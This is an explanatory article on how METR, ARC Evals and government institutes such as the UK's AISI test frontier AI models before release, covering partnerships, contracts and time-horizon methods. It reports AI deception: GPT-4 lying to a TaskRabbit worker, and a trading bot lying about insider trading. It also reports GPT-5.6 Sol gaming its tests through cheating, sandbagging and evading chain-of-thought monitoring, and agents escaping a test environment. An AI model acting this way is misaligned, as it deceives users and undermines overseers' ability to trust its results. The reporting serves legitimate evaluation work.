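# How non-profit AI evaluators work with governments to test models before release

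## Who tests AI models before release, and for whom

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have let outside organisations test some of those models before public release. Some of the testers are independent research groups. The first notable one was ARC Evals, a small American non-profit that renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in December 2023. Others are government offices, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The two kinds of tester often work together. ARC Evals was a partner of the UK government before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and METR is a partner of AISI today. METR has never been part of the UK government, though people confuse the two because they work closely together.

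In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Beth Barnes said she wants someone to check AI systems before they get access to the internet and are released, because she expects that they will at some point be very dangerous. Developers run their own checks, but they also have products to sell, and a government that relies on a developer's account cannot tell whether it is right.

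### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially anything that could cause serious harm. For example, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models with access to software tools could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar challenges.

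A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model hold. For example, a tester might try to persuade a model to help with a cyber attack after it has refused. Safeguards can be strong or weak regardless of how much the model knows about doing harm. Some safeguards protect against the model itself rather than its users. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

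A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its public release. One example is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR summarised in June 2026. The word "deployment" is slightly misleading, because the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for real work for months. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous during that period too, and that testing before release is therefore not an adequate framework for managing the risk.

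A third-party evaluator is any organisation that tests a model it did not develop, as ARC Evals did with GPT-4. The term covers companies and government offices as well as non-profits. It does not mean "auditor", which suggests someone who checks a firm against a fixed standard and vouches for the result. Barnes has written that METR did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that people had been confused about this.

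### What each party gives the others

In most countries, nobody outside the company that developed a model can test it before release unless the developer agrees. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and they have given it access and free tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text by which companies measure and bill the use of a model, and an evaluation that runs a model through hundreds of long tasks uses a great many. Companies also give the AI Security Institute (AISI) privileged access to their development approaches, according to its *About* page. In return, developers get results from outside specialists, which can inform their own decisions about safety.

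Non-profits supply methods and people who know how to use them. METR has published a kit that any government can use to test for dangerous autonomous capabilities. Barnes described it as a suite of tasks, some software, guidelines for accurate measurement and an example protocol. METR also comments on official drafts, and in September 2024 it urged the US government's AI testers to expand their guidance on elicitation, which means prompting a model, giving it tools and tuning it so that a test shows its full ability.

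Researchers who can do this testing are scarce. A September 2026 profile in Business Standard put METR's staff at about 35, with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes had said that the group struggled to find researchers, not money, and METR has since reported around $71 million in new commitments over six months. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, drawn from industry, universities and non-profits.

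National bodies bring money, computing power and state knowledge. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for grants. Some of the money reaches non-profits, including METR, which names AISI among its funders. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office to provide technical help in assessing loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and cannot readily be stopped. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, so the developers' only material contribution is free tokens.

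Government knowledge matters most when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Testers need to know the correct answer to judge the model's, and the correct answer may be classified. Non-profits usually cannot hold classified material. The U.S. Department of Commerce has instructed the US centre for AI testing to develop evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

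The parties also have different intended audiences. AISI describes its purpose as equipping governments to understand the risks, while METR publishes for the public, governments and companies. How much either can publish about a particular model depends largely on its agreement with the developer.

### From ARC Evals to METR

Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the group in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. At first, Barnes was concerned about models that might try to seize power on their own, and much less about what a model might tell a malicious user.

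The team tested early versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude. ARC's public account of that work is dated 17 March 2023 on METR's *Research* page, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4. Later that year ARC Evals described its aim as giving early warning of models with dangerous capabilities. By then it had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and was looking for others. It had also begun to advise governments. In June 2023 it answered a US request for comment on how to hold AI developers accountable.

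On 19 September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became METR, an independent non-profit. The name changed a month after the Bletchley summit, so the same group appears as ARC Evals in documents from the summit and earlier, and as METR in later ones.

METR's stated mission is now broader than early warning. It aims to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well the countermeasures work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". METR says its research historically focused on what AI agents can do on a computer, and that it has more recently studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. According to a footnote to its mission, METR has removed finding new cybersecurity exploits from its list of things AI systems would probably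 do one day, because they now do it.

Three other groups do related work. Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit, studies how to prevent a model from doing damage even if its aims are bad. It joined METR in investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. RAND, a much older and larger American non-profit, has long done research for US defence and security agencies. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who build and use them. It began in 2023 as a non-profit project but may not be one now, so "third-party evaluator" is the safer description.

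### The national bodies

The UK was the first to act, setting up a team in 2023 called the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November 2023, at the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government changed "Safety" to "Security" and said that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime. The institute kept much of its research on AI systems that escape control, and still lists autonomy, control and alignment among its subjects.

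AISI's place in government changed again in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science and technology department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) more specifically places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that includes Number 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. After the move, the institute's website still named the old department as its parent.

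The same reorganisation created a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is easily mistaken for the 2023 team. The new taskforce is meant to promote growth and the use of AI in public services, and it does not test models. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung, who had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI, both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

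The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023, under President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards and has little role in policing companies. On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would shift towards the commercial potential of AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that its new tasks included unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security and a search for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The department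 also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task has no obvious counterpart in the British institute's account of its work.

CAISI has since been given a third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, as the Commerce Department described CAISI in 2025. The name probably changed because federal agencies have been ordered to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The new name is therefore not evidence that the centre tests a different kind of system, and CAISI remains the more familiar name.

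The American centre also has a smaller budget, about $10 million a year, which is roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report of 30 November 2026 carried by WSOC-TV.

Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy. AISI has no statutory power to demand access, so companies can legally refuse it, and ministers' language reflects this. When Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon move beyond human control, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

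The European Commission created the European AI Office in 2024, within its directorate for digital policy, to carry out the EU's AI Act. Unlike the British and American bodies, which can test models but have no regulatory powers, the Office is also a regulator. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine a developer that refuses. The Office still needs outside expertise for the technical side of this work, so it has a contract with METR.

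## The ARC Evals partnership with the UK government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit

The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce asked this non-profit for technical help before the European AI Office did. In its first progress report, published on 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), then 11 weeks old, announced that it would work closely with the group, still called ARC Evals, to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

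### Why the taskforce needed partners

The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. When Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April.

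Hogarth tracked the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to more than 50 by 7 September, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 in its second progress report, on 30 October. This measure is rough because every hire raises the total regardless of ability, but it shows how little experience the government had to start with. Hogarth called recruitment the taskforce's hardest challenge and admitted that it could not match what AI companies paid.

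The taskforce also lacked settled access to the models. In June, several large companies had promised the government early access. Hogarth cited that promise in September, but on 30 October, two days before the summit, he still described working with the companies "to secure" it. By then the taskforce probably had only part of the access it wanted. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer where it hoped to run larger experiments, did not yet exist.

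ARC Evals had already tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic for what the taskforce called "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to spread and adapt without human help. Few other groups outside the companies had run similar tests.

Hogarth probably meant the next generation of models by "just beyond the frontier", though he did not define the phrase, since he wrote in October that a handful of companies would finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could bring another significant jump in capabilities. Evaluators cannot test a model before it exists, so they have to start from existing models and estimate what a better one could do.

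### The partners and what they agreed to do

ARC Evals was one of six organisations in the September announcement. The taskforce added three by mid-October and two more on 30 October, bringing the total to 11.

| Partner | Kind of organisation | Announced in 2023 | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Non-profit | 7 September | Close work on risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
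| Redwood Research | Non-profit | 7 September | Engagement on the same agenda |
| RAND | Non-profit | 7 September | Engagement on the same agenda, with a team that included Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | 7 September | "Deep collaboration" on cybersecurity and frontier AI, led by Heidy Khlaaf |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit | 7 September | Secondment of its co-founders to develop social evaluations |
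| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | 7 September | Link to the wider scientific community before the summit |
| Advai | Company | By 19 October | Contract for research on AI capabilities and safeguards |
| Faculty | Company | By 19 October | Contract in the same programme |
| Gryphon Scientific | Company | By 19 October | Contract in the same programme |
| Apollo Research | AI safety organisation | 30 October | Work on the possible loss of human control over AI |
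| OpenMined | Non-profit | 30 October | Technical infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations |

The Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to help govern new technology, sent its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to work inside the taskforce for a time. The taskforce announced no secondment from ARC Evals, whose staff were to work with the government from outside.

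Trail of Bits had a defined subject to work on under Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software. The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, had more of a liaison role. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, and his team would help the taskforce reach other scientists.

The taskforce used looser wording for Redwood Research and RAND, saying it would be "engaging with" them to advance the agenda it had just described for ARC Evals. This suggests that ARC Evals was the main partner on that subject and the other two were supporting it, although the taskforce did not publish how the three divided the work.

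The taskforce also drew staff from its partners. By September its researchers included people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, as well as DeepMind and Microsoft. Paul Christiano, who co-founded ARC, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and the department's usual conflict-of-interest rules applied to its appointments.

### Contracts, and what is missing for ARC Evals

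Contract records give more detail than the progress reports about some of the partners. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed on 5 September 2023 to pay Faculty, a London AI company, £487,325, according to the department's contract notice, *AI Safety Research Services*. It did not invite rival bids because, it said, only Faculty could supply the service. The work ran until 3 November, the day after the summit, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's online register. A separate entry on Contracts Finder (2023) shows a similar direct award of £122,870 to Advai for work from 25 September to 20 November.

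Both contracts were part of the preparations for Bletchley. According to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), a repost of the government's October announcement, Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific were to study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and the risks around existing safeguards. Their findings would be used in presentations and roundtable discussions at the summit.

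The government has published much less about ARC Evals. Its two progress reports before the summit do not list a contract, payment or deliverables for ARC Evals. They also do not name the models it worked on or describe any results. Web searches for a contract notice in its name found none. The titles of METR's listed posts from autumn 2023 are on other subjects, such as the group's departure from ARC and responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to certain safety measures as its models become more capable. METR's *2023 Year In Review*, published in February 2024, covers the same months.

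The missing notice is weak evidence that ARC Evals worked without a paid contract. The minister Ian Murray (2026) says in *Government Departments* that Contracts Finder has details of central government contracts above £12,000 from that period, so a large contract should appear there. But the web searches did not cover Contracts Finder itself, and the department could have paid ARC Evals through a grant or a smaller contract, or not paid it at all.

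The dates of the other contracts also show that the lists of partners are a poor guide to who was doing paid work at any given time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed Faculty's contract two days before the September progress report, yet Hogarth did not name Faculty as a partner until October. Trail of Bits was a partner from September, but the department's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024), the notice for the company's contract of about £256,000, dates from the following January.

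### The demonstrations on the summit's first day

Hogarth promised a series of ten-minute demonstrations on 1 November covering misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. He expected them to be the most compelling presentations of frontier AI risks that any government had yet given.

The best-documented demonstration concerned insider trading, using confidential company information to trade shares. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, an AI bot used made-up inside information to make an "illegal" purchase of stocks without telling its firm. When asked whether it had used insider information, the bot denied it. Members of the taskforce presented the demonstration, but Apollo Research did the underlying work.

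The bot ran on GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that the model consistently acted illegally and then lied about it when put under different degrees of pressure. The experiment showed that a leading model could deceive its users without being told to, but not how often this would happen in a real firm. It was not a pre-deployment evaluation, since GPT-4 had been public since March.

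In *The UK AI Safety Summit*, published on 4 October 2023, Apollo Research said it had suggested to the taskforce that each evaluator present its own methods and findings and then answer questions on a panel, including about the limits of current tests. Government staff presented the insider trading work instead.

Apollo Research is the only partner with a confirmed part in a specific demonstration. The research by Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific was meant for the summit, but the published accounts do not connect it with a specific presentation. They also do not mention a contribution from ARC Evals. Its work on autonomous replication was relevant to the session on loss of human control and may have informed it without credit, but this is a guess.

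In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government said that the demonstrations and a government discussion paper had helped attendees see the urgency of the main risks. It said attendees found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, though they disagreed about which risks should come first. The government hosted the summit, so this is an assessment of its own event.

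### What governments and companies agreed about testing

The summit produced two agreements. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, backed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and a number of AI companies agreed a statement on testing. China was not part of this second group.

In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that the risks of new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Developers would remain responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders also evaluated the frontier models developed in their countries, especially for dangers to national security, public safety and society.

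Governments also planned to build their own testing capacity. They would share results with other countries where a model was due to be deployed, if it was safe to do so, and work towards common methods and eventually common standards.

The statement did not specify how much access companies should give testers, how long before release testing should start, or what should happen if a test found something dangerous. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. The statement also contained nothing on enforcement, although Apollo Research had asked in October for cooperation on compliance and enforcement so that careful companies would not lose out to those that took shortcuts.

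Non-profit evaluators had no defined role in it either. Governments would work with "the private sector and other relevant sectors", which could include a group such as ARC Evals but did not commit governments to working with one.

British officials later described the agreement in stronger terms than its published text, in which participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing. According to the ministerial statement of 9 November, companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models and committed to let the UK's new institute test models before deployment. In February, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release. Companies may have promised more in private, but the published text supports the weaker reading.

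Sunak also overstated how new outside testing was. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he claimed that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. Eight weeks earlier, his own taskforce had reported that ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing before release. The new developments at Bletchley were that governments would take part in outside testing and that more companies accepted the idea.

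Sources disagree about whether eight or nine companies took part. On the day, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, posted that there were eight, and Infosecurity Magazine repeated the figure. Hogarth later counted nine. The official statement lists ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so nine is the better figure. The difference is probably xAI, which is missing from the magazine's otherwise identical list.

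PauseAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on models larger than GPT-4 until there are proper legal safeguards, called the agreement a step in the right direction but thought it dangerous to rely on pre-deployment testing alone. It argued that models can leak and that people can add capabilities after training. It also argued that a model that could copy itself might escape from the developer before deployment, and doubted that anyone knew how to test for that ability safely. ARC Evals had been trying to measure the same ability, and later, as METR, it similarly argued that models can be dangerous before release.

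### From taskforce to institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on the day of the testing agreement. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute would run evaluations both independently and with external organisations. The institute also aimed to support private evaluators rather than compete with them.

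The UK government reserved national-security evaluations for governments because of the sensitive knowledge involved. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) added as a further reason that such tests "could have legal ramifications for private actors".

By 5 February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models from leading companies before release. Hogarth said its network included more than 20 organisations, about double the number in October. He named only three of the additions: Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse. He did not mention ARC Evals, which by then was called METR.

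Some of the newer partners supplied specific tests. In January the department agreed to pay FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, £235,084 for evaluations of what models can do in biology with software tools (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024). The next month it agreed to pay Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, about £155,000 to write sets of test tasks, according to the department's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024). It again awarded both contracts without competition because it judged that nobody else could do the work.

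The institute was also building its own ability to run the kind of tests ARC Evals had run. Its plans for 2024 included testing whether AI systems could replicate autonomously, deceive people and create more powerful models. The government therefore no longer depended on partners for all its expertise in this area, though it still bought test material and specialist knowledge from outside.

### Later summits

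The countries at Bletchley had agreed that South Korea would co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person one. Neither host had to keep model testing central to the agenda. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicted that each could shape its summit around its own national goals, as the UK had done, and pointed to France's support for domestic and open-source AI.

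By the Seoul summit in May 2024, government testers had begun to form partnerships with one another. The UK had agreed at Bletchley to develop evaluation tools with Singapore. In April 2024 it signed a memorandum with the United States to make their institutes' testing, standards and research compatible. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in the week of the summit, a new partnership with Canada would let the UK and Canadian institutes share expertise and lend each other staff.

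Hogarth wanted these links to grow into a network of institutes, which would let governments divide the work and make it simpler for a company to deal with several countries about testing. He thought universities, companies and civil society also had a part in coordinating this work. The institute had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use, so a non-profit could build tests with the same tools as the government.

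## What a pre-deployment capability evaluation involves

METR and AISI use different tests but follow much the same steps. They decide which harm they are worried about, choose tasks that indicate whether a model could contribute to it, and measure how well skilled people do those tasks. Then they get access to the model, try to get the best performance they can from it, run it on the tasks repeatedly, and read the transcripts to see how it got its results. Finally, they estimate what the model can do and judge what that implies about risk. They try to finish the early steps before a developer gives them access, because they may then have only a couple of weeks to work with the model.

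### Choosing tasks that stand for a harm

Evaluators have to test a model for specific dangers because nobody can test for danger in general. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published under its former name, describes how the institute starts with risk modelling. It traces the steps by which a particular ability, such as writing code, could lead to a particular harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure.

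The risk model affects the details of the test. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should resemble a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recordings of beginners using AI. A low score in one area of cybersecurity does not rule out danger, because models' performance varies greatly between areas. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use a safer task instead, and they need evidence that it is a fair substitute.

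METR focuses mostly on what an AI system could do on its own. Its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered three dangers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. The first was automated AI research and development, which could make models improve faster than anyone can manage. The second was "rogue replication", in which a model spreads outside human control. The third was strategic sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people it works for.

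ARC Evals' test of GPT-4 in early 2023 was a simpler attempt to measure replication. The team connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then examined whether this system, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. In one of the smaller tasks, GPT-4 sought help from a worker on the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have a visual impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. In the system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the versions ARC Evals tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The result was preliminary because ARC Evals had not tested the final version or trained the model further for the task. ARC Evals also had no scale for measuring how close GPT-4 had come to replicating.

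AISI breaks some hard tasks into stages and gives partial credit for each, because a test that every model fails doesn't show how close any of them is to passing.

AISI's cheapest tests are sets of questions, which a second AI model marks using an expert's grading guide. They cover many topics quickly, but AISI does not think strong claims should rest on them alone. Agent tests, which include many of its cyber tests, give the model tools and ask it to complete a multi-step task. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, usually trying each scenario only once. The slowest tests are human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. These come closest to measuring whether the model makes someone better at causing harm, which is the central question about misuse. AISI also uses them to work out what score on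 a cheaper test should cause concern.

METR relies mainly on agent tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe its original suite of 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. These examples show the range:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
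|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

### Timing skilled people

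METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so that it can put very different tasks on one scale. It recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks.

Kwa and colleagues then took the geometric mean of the times for successful human attempts at each task, which is less affected by a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average. They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used researchers' estimates.

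People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Leaving out the failed attempts probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finished may have been unusually quick or well suited to the task.

The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. When METR tried the method on some of its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An eight-hour task on METR's scale therefore takes a capable newcomer eight hours, while someone who knows the code well might finish it in under two.

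According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), an eight-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need, and the model may take much more or less time.

### Obtaining the model and drawing out its ability

Evaluators want access to more than the version of a model that the public will use, because that version's refusals may hide a dangerous ability. AISI asks for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch safeguards off. It also wants to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a task) and talk regularly with the developer's own testers.

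Developers do not always provide all of this. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which let METR's software send requests to the model while it stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). It also provided a guide to setting up the model with Codex, its software for coding agents.

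The evaluators then have to get the model's best performance, because a model can fail a task it is capable of if it has poor instructions or no suitable tools. AISI tries different prompts, adjusts settings such as how random the model's answers are, fine-tunes the model and looks for ways around its safeguards. It also builds scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, handle files and correct its own mistakes.

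Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. This matters most when evaluators are worried about a well-funded, patient user, who may keep improving the prompts and tools for months after release. AISI acknowledges that it is still far from being able to claim that it has found the most such a user could get from a model.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model passes a task and then count that task in the results, the score partly reflects prompts tailored to that task. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and the final test.

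Comparisons between models are harder to keep fair. If a team spends three weeks on elicitation for one model and three days for another, it will find a difference caused by the unequal effort. AISI considers it an open question how much effort each model should get.

### Running the tasks and reading the transcripts

A model may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and scored each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at a level that represented human performance.

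A model can pass a task without solving the problem. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these revealed information about the tests it would face. The automatic scorer would have counted such runs as successes, so METR has to look for cheating separately.

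A model might also do badly on purpose, for instance because it expects a high score to delay its release. Researchers often call this sandbagging. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging.

This method depends on the written reasoning being informative. METR tested that by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that it had done so. This is good evidence that written reasoning reveals complicated plans, but weaker evidence that it reveals simple ones, such as deciding to give a wrong answer, which a model may not need to write down.

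Developers also run similar checks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 of the model's transcripts.

### The assurance checklist

Testing cannot settle every doubt about a result. If a developer had trained a model to keep its written reasoning looking harmless, METR could read all of that reasoning and still be wrong about what the model was doing, and running more tasks would not reveal the training.

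When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about things OpenAI knew but METR could not test. METR reports that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

The checklist makes an evaluation's assumptions explicit, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the developer's claims, but it does not make those claims more reliable. METR probably had to take many of the answers on trust, and even an honest developer can be wrong about its own training process.

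For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's company-wide Frontier Risk Report. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought, which means not penalising the model for what it wrote in its written reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

The evaluators now have a human time for each task and a record of how often the model passed. METR summarises these as a time horizon, usually the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues find it by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

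P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. The base of the logarithm affects only the size of β, and with base 2, β gives the effect of each doubling in task length.

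On METR's original suite, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR did not make the calculations in the rest of this example, which use only those two numbers.

Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes about 3.42 doublings. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.41. With this β, the formula gives a success rate of about 71% on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by about a third.

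A model with a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours would still fail about three in ten one-hour tasks. Anyone relying on the model for ordinary work needs the horizon at a success rate of 80% or higher. Someone worried about a single dangerous success might look at the horizon at 50% or lower, since an attacker can often try again.

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of four to six for earlier models. They also warned that they had too little data to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%.

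Part of the problem may be the formula's assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 falls just inside the 2-to-30-minute range, where small changes in the pass rate could change it a lot.

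Nguyen and Fithian's version also predicted results better than METR's formula on data they had held back. They do not reject time horizons but recommend publishing them with plots that show how well the curve fits.

Even when the curve fits well, a single model's time horizon remains very uncertain. The upper limit of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which it attributed to noise from limited data. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Kwa and colleagues are more confident about the trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. The method is less reliable for a pre-deployment evaluation, which is about one model.

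### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one set of runs

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on reading the transcripts. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run with its standard agent software. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
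| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
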